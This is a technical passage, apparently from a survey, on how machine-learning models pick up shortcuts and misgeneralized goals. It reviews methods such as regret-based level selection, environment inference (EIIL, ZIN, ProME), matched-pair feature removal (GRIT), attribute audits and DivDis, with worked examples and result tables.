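Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level could then find it anywhere in the level.

A small amount of variation is not always enough. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

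Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the shortcut and the true goal lead to different behaviour, and suppose that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the shortcut then loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and

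$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then training can end with an agent that follows the shortcut. With exceptions in 1% of levels, for example, ignoring them costs at most 0.01.

In two of three grid-based mazes, agents trained in the usual way needed exceptions in about 10% of levels before they learned the right goal. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

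The same study tried training methods that select levels by *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. An agent that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so these methods train it on more such levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced one worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used the exact value of the best possible reward, which developers usually don't know. With a rougher estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze.

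Choosing among the training levels cannot help if none of them separates the shortcut from the goal. In that case, the regret-based methods succeeded only if they could also edit levels and an edit could move the cheese out of the corner.

A small share of exceptions is easier to use in an invariance test than in ordinary training, provided someone has recorded which examples they are. A developer could treat the 2,000 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins as a separate environment. Reaching the right-hand end earns the reward every time in the other levels but much less often in these, so the shortcut would fail the test.

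### Shortcuts left over from earlier training

A shortcut can also come from data that the developer never examines, because many models go through several stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that had to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They trained 12 agents on one object each and then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents in total. They then let each agent choose between two objects, in 276 pairings.

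During single-object training, colour and shape were completely correlated with the reward, so the training data did not determine which of them the agent would follow. Shape tended to have more influence than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Which of several equally good cues a network follows evidently depends on details of the task, and it would be unwise to assume that it will be the one the designer intended.

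Brown and Young also found that agents kept some preference for features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

These are small agents in simple mazes, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in larger models. But it gives developers a reason to examine earlier training stages as well as the latest data set. If a developer divides the second stage's data into environments, none of them will contain the conditions that produced the first stage's preference. The developer could vary those conditions by comparing copies of the model with different first stages.

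### Questions to ask about a dataset

The people who collected the data can usually answer these questions better than someone who has only the files.

1. **What usually accompanies the label in the real world?** A specialist can list conditions, settings and habits that tend to occur together with it. For each one, ask how often it occurs without the label, and whether those cases matter in deployment.
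2. **What did people already know or do when they recorded the input?** Look for marks, devices, treatments and changes in procedure that follow from a diagnosis or a suspicion. The time at which each input was recorded is often more useful here than the name of the site.
3. **Who or what produced the labels?** Ask for the instructions, the time allowed and the measuring method. If all the environments share them, comparing environments provides no check on their systematic errors.
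4. **Which steps did all the examples go through?** These include filters, file conversions, templates and scripts. If positive and negative examples took different routes before somebody combined them, each route may have left a trace.
5. **What never changes in the training tasks?** Check position, order, length and format, including choices that seemed too trivial to document. The position of the coin was such a choice.
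6. **Which environment would break the link between each suspected cue and the label?** Describe it concretely, for example as X-rays taken before treatment. Then count how many such cases the data contain, and check whether anyone has labelled them as a separate group.
7. **What did the model learn before this data set?** Ask which data and tasks earlier stages used, and whether they rewarded a cue that the current data would not reveal.

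## Re-splitting the data to expose a constant shortcut

A developer who cannot collect new data can still regroup the existing data. A shortcut that is equally strong in every hospital may vary in strength between groups formed another way. If a cue sometimes fails to match the label, the developer can make its strength vary by putting the examples where it matches in one group and the rest in another.

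### Splitting the running example by agreement

We can pool the two environments of the running example and split the data again in any of three ways. For each split, the table shows how often each cue agrees with the label in the two resulting groups.

| Split by whether | Group sizes | C | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G agrees with the label | 85% and 15% | 75% and 75% | 85% and 85% | 100% and 0% |
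| C agrees with the label | 75% and 25% | 100% and 0% | 85% and 85% | 85% and 85% |
| the ERM model is right | 91% and 9% | 80% and 20% | 90% and 37% | 90% and 37% |

With the first split, the invariance test rejects the global shortcut G and accepts the core feature C. It also accepts A, because each new group contains equal parts of the two old environments. The developer should therefore keep the old environments and divide each one by whether G agrees with the label. Of the three cues, only C agrees with the label at the same rate in all four groups.

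The second split has the opposite effect, making the test reject C and accept both shortcuts. The third split makes all three cues vary, because the ERM model uses all three. C varies most, so a developer who discards the least stable cue would discard the core feature.

The first split leads to the rejection of G because of how the developer formed the groups, so the rejection is not new evidence about G. ICP's guarantee also does not cover environments that depend on the label. The developer can use the split to train a model that ignores G if there is some other reason to think that G is a shortcut.

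C stays at 75% only because C and G make their errors independently. Suppose blurred images spoil both cues, so that C agrees with the label 80% of the time when G does. To average 75%, C must then agree only 47% of the time when G does not, and the test rejects C too. C can also fail the test if G's errors are more common for one label. If G agrees with 95% of positive labels and 75% of negative ones, positives make up 56% of the first group but only 17% of the second. Balancing the labels within each group solves this second problem.

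### Environment inference, step by step

A developer who doesn't know about G cannot split the data by it. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) instead use a trained model's mistakes to split the data. Their method, EIIL, has three steps.

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability $q_i$ of belonging to group 1, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates invariance as strongly as possible.
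3. Assign the examples to groups according to these probabilities, and train a new model from scratch for invariance across the groups.

Step 2 reverses the usual roles in IRMv1. The model stays fixed, and the optimizer changes the environments to increase the penalty:

$$\max_q \sum_{e=1}^{2} \left| \frac{d}{dw}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\, s_i,\, y_i\big) \Big|_{w=1} \right|,$$

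where $s_i$ is the reference model's score for example $i$, $q_i(1)=q_i$ and $q_i(2)=1-q_i$.

For log loss, we can work out the best split by hand. With labels coded +1 or −1, let $m_i = y_i s_i$, which is positive if the reference model is right. The example's contribution to the derivative is

$$-\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

which is negative for right answers and positive for wrong ones. Mixing the two kinds in one group makes them cancel, so the largest total comes from putting all the wrong answers in one group and all the right ones in the other. If the reference model copies G, this gives the first row of the table above; if it copies C, the second.

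### What the inferred groups achieved

On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues discarded the environment labels and inferred new groups. ERM classified 13.8% of test images correctly, IRM with the original environments 65.5%, and IRM with the inferred groups 68.4%.

The inferred groups can work better than the original ones because the relationship between colour and label differs more between them. The chance that a green digit has a given label differs by 10 percentage points between the original environments. It differs by 100 points between the inferred groups if one contains all the images where colour agrees with the label and the other contains the rest.

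Part of the gain may come from how IRM weights the groups rather than from its penalty. IRM adds up the average loss of each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. If colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, it is right for half of the total weight, which makes it useless even to a model trained on the same sum without the penalty.

The result also depends on label noise. At the usual 25%, the reference model learns colour. When Creager and colleagues lowered the noise to between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed, although ERM did well. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked at every noise level.

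Waterbirds was a harder test because only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. EIIL reached 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for GroupDRO with the true group labels. Creager and colleagues used GroupDRO in step 3 here as well, so the result is evidence for the inferred groups rather than for an invariance penalty.

Their experiment on toxic comments shows that such a gain is easy to misread. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the reference model that did best on validation data gave every comment the same score. The inferred groups were therefore just the toxic and the non-toxic comments, and the split did not reveal a hidden shortcut.

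### Making the reference model follow the shortcut

On Waterbirds, EIIL worked best with a reference model trained for a single pass through the data. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features like the background first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the network learns a shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut is frequent and stronger, and that the shortcut dominates the output early in training.

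Stopping early would not help in the running example, where all the cues are equally easy to read. After one gradient step from zero, a linear model weights C, A and G in the ratio 5:7:7 and makes the same predictions as the fully trained ERM model.

Splitting by training mistakes also fails when a model memorizes the data. ERM reached 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds, so it left no mistakes to split by. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) avoids this by training two classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and grouping examples by the mistakes each one makes on the half it did not see. Each classifier is also trained to reproduce the other's confident mistakes, which is meant to strengthen its reliance on the shortcut. Held-out mistakes can still come from a noisy core feature.

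*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the data by degree of confidence instead of by whether the model's predictions are right or wrong. For each example, the method takes the similarity to the average representation of its own class, subtracts the similarity to the other class's average, and splits the data at the median difference. The paper proves that if the model has learned the shortcut clearly enough and at most half the examples conflict with it, all the conflicting examples fall in the lower half. For G, this would give agreement rates of 70% and 100%, a smaller contrast than 0% and 100% but with groups of equal size. In the paper's experiments, 68% of the lower half and 1% of the upper half conflicted with the shortcut.

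Training across these two groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% with a penalty and 73.0% without it. Taking the split from a separate, frozen model gave 69.0%. ProME then refits the last layer on validation examples whose shortcut values are known. After this step, the two sources of the split gave 90.3% and 90.6%, so the choice between them made little difference. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not have the validation labels that this step requires.

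### Why pooled data cannot choose the split

*ZIN* shows that no refinement of the reference model can work in general. Its example has two yes-or-no features with the following joint probabilities.

| Agrees with the label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both features | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |

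Two different processes produce this table. In the first, $X_1$ is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, $X_2$ is the core feature and agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the environments gives the same data in either case.

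Unlike in the earlier two-worlds argument, recorded environments would identify the core feature here, because only that feature is stable across them. The theorem in *ZIN* generalizes the example by showing that, for any pooled distribution in which a shortcut is related to the label, another process could produce the same distribution with the shortcut as a core feature. The proof reorders the factors of the joint distribution, much as in the two-worlds argument.

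To test this on images, the researchers built a second version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the core feature and shape is the unstable shortcut. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM with recorded environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |

EIIL discarded colour both times. Its success on the original benchmark depends on the assumption that whatever ERM learns most readily is the shortcut, which happened to be true there.

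### Time, place and other recorded variables

More information can replace that assumption. *ZIN* assumes that each example comes with an extra variable $Z$, such as the time or place of recording, and lets the training procedure group examples only by a function $\rho(Z)$. As in EIIL, the procedure looks for the groups that violate invariance most, but it can't sort examples by their labels.

Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest log loss that any classifier can reach from $X$. *ZIN* requires two conditions:

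- *The core features stay invariant.* The core features $X_v$ satisfy the invariance condition for every grouping $\rho$: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$.
- *Every shortcut varies.* For each shortcut $X_s^k$, some grouping satisfies $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge c$, where $c$ is a positive constant.

These conditions are sufficient to identify the core features under some further assumptions, for example that adding a feature never hides a shortcut's instability. They are also necessary, because the method drops some core features if the first fails and keeps a shortcut if the second fails.

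Suppose both hospitals in the running example replaced their scanners halfway through the study, and G agreed with the label 95% of the time before the change and 75% afterwards. Splitting the data by hospital gives 85% agreement at both, but splitting it by date gives 95% and 75%, which exposes G. C still passes, provided the doctors did not change their diagnostic criteria at the same time. If G's agreement had also been 85% in every month, splitting by date would not expose it.

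A simulation in *ZIN* shows both outcomes. Each example comes from a point on a map. The core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, while how often the shortcut agrees with the label depends on the point's second coordinate but not its first. The table shows the lowest accuracy over four test environments.

| Information available for forming groups | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
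| Second coordinate | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | 16.8% |
| The inputs | 26.0% |
| The inputs and labels | 58.9% |

ERM scored 16.6%. Splitting by the first coordinate was no better than not splitting at all, because the shortcut is constant along it.

The last row violates the first condition. If the groups can depend on the label, a method can put positive examples in one group and negative examples in the other, and then even the core features fail the invariance test. EIIL can do this because it chooses a separate group probability for every labelled example. One way to limit the problem is to restrict the assignment. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025), which infers groups for simulated physical systems, assigns whole trajectories. It also looks for the assignment with the lowest loss rather than the strongest violation of invariance, so each group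 is meant to contain trajectories that follow the same law.

A suitable $Z$ must not be a direct cause or effect of the label, and any causal path between them must pass through the core features. In a land-cover task, the researchers trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on data from Africa. Grouping by location gave 66.1% accuracy, and grouping by climate gave 62.5%. They attribute the difference to climate being informative about the land cover itself. ERM reached 58.3% and EIIL 64.8%, so EIIL's assumption was probably close to true for these data.

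The second condition is easier to meet when several variables are recorded. In a smile-recognition task where gender was the shortcut, the method never received gender labels. Its lowest accuracy was 47.6% with one other annotated attribute, such as age or eyeglasses, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with groups based on gender reached 75.0%.

### When no examples disagree

Re-splitting works only if the data contains examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree. If G agreed with the label every time, the group of disagreeing examples would be empty, and a reference model that copied G would make no errors. Splitting by date or place would not help either, because G would predict the label perfectly in every group. A developer would then need something from outside the training data, such as altered inputs.

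Almost complete correlation is nearly as difficult. At 99% agreement, 1,000 examples contain about ten exceptions, and some of those may be labelling errors.

The kind of exception also matters. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 80% of images. They tested networks on digits that had another digit's usual colour. Accuracy was 97.6% when the other 20% of training images had reused the colours of other digits, but only 38.7% when those images had used colours from outside this set.

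In the first case, a colour like red still occurs with only one digit, even though a fifth of the images break the general pattern. Splitting the majority from the exceptions doesn't expose this correlation, because red never appears among the exceptions. A cue with only two values, like G, doesn't have this problem, because every exception pairs a value seen in the majority with the other label.

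### Telling a useful split from a harmful one

Group statistics cannot show whether a split exposes a shortcut or discards the core feature, because the first two rows of the opening table mirror each other. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes two checks on constructed environments: whether single features carry information about the group, and whether the inputs account for any link between group and label. These checks can catch groups that are pure noise or that merely encode the label. In the running example, however, no single cue carries information about the group, whether the developer splits by G's agreement or by C's, so the first check would reject both the useful split and the harmful one.

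Training accuracy is higher for the wrong split. When the data are split by G's agreement and the old environments are kept, the new model relies on C and is right on 75% of the training data. When the data are split by C's agreement alone, the new model relies on A and G and is right on 85%.

Looking at the examples the reference model got wrong is more informative. On Waterbirds, the inferred group consisted mostly of land birds on water and water birds on land. Anyone who knows the task would recognize this as a split by background. If an inferred group instead contains birds that are hard to identify on any background, the reference model was probably using the bird itself.

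If the core feature's errors come from careless labelling, the developer can check what the split follows by having experts relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the old labels. The experts will overturn many labels in the group of mistakes and few in the other if the split follows the core feature, but about the same share in both if it follows an unrelated shortcut.

Creager and colleagues propose choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data with the kind of shift expected in deployment, because a large drop suggests that the model relies on something unstable. The developer can also try several reference models, train a final model from each split, and compare the results on labelled cases from deployment. If A and G no longer predict the label there, about 55 cases are enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 50% with 80% power. If the shortcuts still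 hold in those cases, the model that uses them will score higher.

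## Testing by intervention, matched pairs and alternative models

The most direct way to get information missing from the training data is to change the suspected cue and see whether the model's answers change.

### Randomizing a suspected cue

The developer measures the model's accuracy on labelled cases it has not seen, then replaces only the cue in each input with a random value and measures accuracy again. In the running example, the percentages of correct predictions are as follows.

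| Model | Nothing changed | G randomized | A and G randomized | C randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on C and G | 85.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| C alone | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| ERM on all three cues | 91.4 | 80.0 | 62.5 | 85.0 |

Training with V-REx or full IRM produces the classifier in the top row, which satisfies the invariance condition exactly but loses 35 percentage points when G is random. About 25 cases are enough to detect a drop that large, according to the sample-size formula given earlier.

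The ERM model loses only 11.4 points when G alone is random, and would lose the same if A alone were. When both are random it loses 28.9, more than the two single losses combined, because the model can still partly rely on one shortcut when only the other is random. In the extreme case, an X-ray carries two hospital markers and the model needs only one, so erasing either one alone has no effect. A developer with several suspected shortcuts should randomize them one at a time and then all together.

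In a version of the test that needs no labels, the developer flips the cue and counts how many predictions change. Flipping G changes every prediction of the classifier on C and G, 32.5% of the ERM model's predictions, and none of the predictions based on C alone.

Unlike re-splitting, an intervention works even when a shortcut always matches the label, because the developer can create the missing combinations. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (*Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, 2023) trained 100 networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, orientation, scale and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Every network scored perfectly on validation data of the same kind. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures in which only one cue still matched the label, and all 100 did best when that cue was colour.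 In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label, every network's predictions followed ethnicity.

### What a drop in accuracy means

A drop in accuracy when a cue is randomized shows that the model uses the cue, but not that the cue is a shortcut. Randomizing the core feature C lowers the accuracy of the model that uses only C from 75% to 50%, so anyone who treated every drop as a fault would reject the core feature.

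The developer scores the edited inputs against the old labels, which assumes that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. This assumption is reasonable when the edit changes a metal token on an X-ray, but wrong when it changes the shadow on the lung. The two hypothetical worlds described earlier, in which C and G trade places as the core feature, also differ in whether a given edit changes the right answer. If there is any doubt, the developer can have a radiologist read the edited images without having seen the originals, and check whether the diagnoses change.

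Edits can also have side effects. If a grey box covers the token, the model may react to the box itself. Covering a token-free area of the same size in the same image gives a baseline for that reaction. The main limitation is that somebody has to name the cue before it can be tested.

### When nobody can edit the cue

Some cues, such as a patient's age, affect the whole image. If the cue is recorded, the developer can hold it constant by comparing only cases that share the same value. The score based on C and G has an AUC of 0.91 among all cases, but 0.75 among cases with a positive G. A score based on C alone has an AUC of 0.75 in both groups, so all of the combined score's advantage came from G. The researchers at Warwick similarly tested their cancer models within a single group of tumours.

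Researchers can also change the correlation in the training data and retrain the model. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* does this for age and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the original chest X-ray data, patients with an effusion were 51.3 years old on average and those without one were 48.2. The researchers made a biased version by preferentially dropping older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They also made a balanced version, in which they expected no shortcut learning. Models trained on the biased version represented age more strongly, and the researchers could recover a patient's age from them with an average error of 9.18 years. A model can represent age without relying on it, so the model's behaviour needs to be measured as well.

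Balancing discards more data when the correlation is stronger. To make G uninformative in the running example, the developer has to keep all the cases where it disagrees with the label and an equal number where it agrees, which leaves 30% of the data. If G always agreed with the label, no data would be left. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures with perfect accuracy. Comparing groups or balancing the data cannot help there, so somebody would have to scan more patients, with and without fractures, on the same machines.

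### Matched pairs

A developer who cannot name the cue may still know that two inputs should get the same answer, such as the same bird against two backgrounds or tissue samples from one patient under two microscopes. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses these *invariant pairs* to find which variation a model should ignore. The method works on features from a fixed pretrained network, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$.

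1. For each of $k$ pairs, compute the difference $\delta_j = \phi(x_j) - \phi(x_j')$.
2. Average the products of these differences, which gives the pair covariance
$$\tilde\Sigma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j \delta_j^\top .$$
3. Find the $r$ directions in which the pairs differ most (the leading eigenvectors of $\tilde\Sigma$), and remove them from the features of every example.
4. Train a predictor on what is left, by ERM or any other compatible method. Choose $r$ on validation data.

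The result depends on whether the pairs vary every cue the model should ignore (*coverage*) and whether they keep the core feature stable enough that the method doesn't remove it (*precision*).

Both matter in the running example. Suppose a developer collects 256 pairs, of which 200 differ only in G and 20 only in A. The other 36 differ only in C, because careless cropping cut off part of the lesion. The average squared differences are then 0.56 for C, 0.31 for A and 3.13 for G. With $r=1$, the method removes G and leaves a model that follows A. With $r=2$, it removes G and C, which is worse because C is the core feature. If the developer instead has 128 pairs for G, 92 for A and the same 36 faulty ones, $r=2$ removes both shortcuts and leaves C. The method can therefore work with some faulty pairs, as long as every shortcut varies more across the pairs than the core feature does.

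An older approach, the *consistency penalty*, uses the same pairs and adds the squared difference between each pair's two scores to the training loss. The penalty applies to every direction in which the pairs differ, including the core feature's direction if the pairs are noisy. GRIT removes the selected directions completely and does not penalize the others.

Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains in deployment. Once the number of pairs, $k$, exceeds roughly the number of feature dimensions, the part of the bound due to imperfect pairs shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. That part also depends on the noise in the pairs relative to the cue that varies least, so a thousand more pairs that vary G do little to reduce the error from A. The bound assumes that some linear part of the features has a stable relation to the label. Their main experiments used up to 256 pairs with 512-dimensional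 features, which is too few for the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate to apply.

### Results with matched pairs

The table shows the percentage of correct test predictions for a version of Colored MNIST with 256 pairs (the same digit in both colours) and worst-group accuracy for a version of Waterbirds with 240 pairs (the same bird on land and on water).

| Training method | Digits, no pairs | Digits, GRIT | Birds, no pairs | Birds, GRIT |
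|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| IRMv1 | 59.9 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 78.8 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| GroupDRO | 30.9 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 |

GRIT improved all eight training methods that Bai and colleagues tried on each data set, and it beat the consistency penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. On the bird photographs, both invariance penalties did worse than ERM when all three methods were trained without pairs, but better when all three were trained with them, so the pairs seem to supply information that the penalties could not get from the environments.

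These conditions are favourable because the researchers knew the shortcut when they built the pairs, and because they chose settings using validation data with group labels for the bird images and held-out colour environments for the digit images.

A third data set, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, since the background and a second object in the picture are both correlated with the type of car. The columns for a changed background and a changed object are also an intervention test, because each shows accuracy when only that cue's correlation with the label changes.

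| Pairs | Background changed | Object changed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 vary the background | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| 256 vary the object | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 |
| 128 of each | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 |

ERM depends more on the background than on the object. Pairs that vary only the background correct its reliance on the background, but accuracy with a changed object falls from 76.0% to 68.4%, probably because the model now relies more on the object, the remaining shortcut. In the running example, V-REx likewise gave G more weight when it dropped A. After removing one shortcut, a developer should test the others again.

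Developers can also use pairs only for testing, by running an existing model on both members of each pair and measuring how much the scores differ. This requires no labels or retraining. The differences between two repeated measurements under identical conditions show how much of the difference within pairs is noise.

The main difficulty is obtaining the pairs. Compositing a bird onto a new background is easy, but imaging the same patient at two hospitals is not. The advantage of a two-hospital pair is that it varies everything the hospitals do differently, including things nobody has thought of. However, if both hospitals put the same marker on their X-rays, the marker never varies within a pair, and neither the test nor GRIT will detect it.

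### Auditing the recorded attributes

Someone who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can start with the metadata that comes with many data sets. *Data AUDIT* (2023) checks each recorded attribute of medical images, such as the patient's sex or the type of camera, for two properties. *Utility* is how much information the attribute gives about the label. *Detectability* is whether a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute is risky if it has both. A patient's postcode may predict a diagnosis well, but a model given only the X-ray may be unable to infer the postcode.

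For a balanced yes-or-no label, the information in a cue that agrees with it at rate $p$ is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

On the pooled data this gives 0.39 bits for A and for G, and 0.19 for C. The global shortcut ties for first place because utility doesn't depend on differences between environments. This is the main advantage of an audit over an invariance test. The core feature will also appear in the ranking if somebody has recorded it, so deciding which features are shortcuts still requires a judgement about the task.

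Detectability is easy to overestimate. Suppose G is a note in the patient's file that leaves no trace in the image. A model given only C can still predict G correctly 67.5% of the time, because C and G are both related to the label. The auditor can avoid this error by measuring detectability separately among positive and negative cases, since C carries no information about G within either group.

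*Data AUDIT* reports that its screening reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts that bias a model, across hundreds of trained models. The researchers then applied it to the natural attributes of a popular skin-lesion image dataset. G-AUDIT, which the same group published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, likewise ranks recorded attributes by how well they predict the label and how detectable they are.

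An audit takes little effort, but it cannot rank an attribute that nobody recorded. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* avoids this limit for a few image properties by using "detectives", networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays in a data set with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, its property predicts the label in that data set. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of those three came from a single site, so the method doesn't need several environments, but it can only test properties that someone has already thought of.

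### Training models that disagree

If two cues both predict the training labels perfectly, ordinary training produces a model that relies on one of them, and the developer never sees the alternative. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several predictors at once and push them to make different predictions. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled cases from the setting where people will use the model.

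It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, normally two. Write $f_i$ for head $i$ and $\hat y_i$ for its predictions on the unlabelled cases. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training data, so every head has to fit the labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled cases, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third keeps the proportion of positive predictions near an expected value, so that a head can't minimise the second term by giving every case the same answer.

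Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer on every unlabelled case while using the same cue. Requiring the heads' answers to be independent rules this out.

If every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, one head can learn to classify by the animal and the other by the background. Both are right on every training picture, but they disagree about a cow in the desert. The developer then labels the cases on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, though a single label was enough in one task. A person can sometimes choose without any new labels by looking at heatmaps of the regions each head relies on.

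Lee and colleagues tested this on data with complete correlations. They removed every exception from the Waterbirds training set, so water birds appeared only on water and land birds only on land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and choosing the better one with the same selection procedure gave 36.0%, because both had learned the background. In another task, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and both halves predicted the label. When the halves no longer matched, earlier methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75%.

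DivDis roughly doubles the computation per training step because each step also processes unlabelled cases. On the ordinary version of CelebA, which contains exceptions, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when they were tuned without them.

DivDis requires every head to fit the training data, which also limits the shortcuts it can find. Lee and colleagues state that the heads will not become diverse if only one function achieves a low training loss. In the running example, a head that followed C would be wrong on 25% of the training data, against 8.6% for ERM, so training would push it back towards A and G. Raising G's agreement to 100% would not help, because C would still fit the labels badly. DivDis suits problems like the stars and moons, where the core feature and the shortcut both fit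 almost perfectly, but not problems with a constant shortcut and a noisy core feature.

### What the disagreement depends on

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that trains its models one after another and rewards disagreement on every unlabelled case. They found that the methods' success depends heavily on how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the unlabelled data.

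- If it is right half the time, a predictor that follows the core feature agrees with one that follows the shortcut in half the cases. The two are independent, which is what DivDis rewards.
- If it is always wrong, the two predictors disagree everywhere, which is what D-BAT rewards.
- If it is always right, the two predictors give identical answers and no method of this kind can separate them.

Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best point. This is a problem for developers, who usually don't know how often an unidentified shortcut holds in deployment. If the shortcut G were right for 90% of the new hospital's patients, the correct predictor would agree with G on those patients, and a penalty that favors independence would steer the second head away from the correct predictor.

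The choice of network mattered nearly as much. Benoit and colleagues tried various architectures and pretraining methods, and the second-best was 10 to 20 points behind the best. No single network was best on both of their data sets, and performance on a standard image benchmark did not predict which would work. The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In a D-BAT experiment with one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet scored 56.7%. With the same training data but a different unlabelled set, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

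Adding heads didn't help. With the second-best network on Waterbirds without exceptions, the best DivDis head had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Even these accuracies require always picking the best head. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of almost twice as many predictors as unlabelled cases can satisfy the diversity requirement even if none of them beats guessing. Training heads to disagree produces candidates, but whether any of them uses the core feature depends on which features the network tends to learn.

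Because unlabelled deployment data may not exist yet, Scimeca and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the fully correlated pictures. It produced combinations of colour and shape that had never occurred in training, and they trained their 100 networks to disagree on these generated pictures. With the objective adapted from DivDis, 94 networks still followed colour, six followed scale and none followed shape. A more aggressive objective reduced the number following colour to 75, and four followed shape, but average accuracy on the original kind of data fell from 100% to 62%. If shape were the core feature, the developer would still have to identify those four networks among the 100.

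### Replacing information with an assumption

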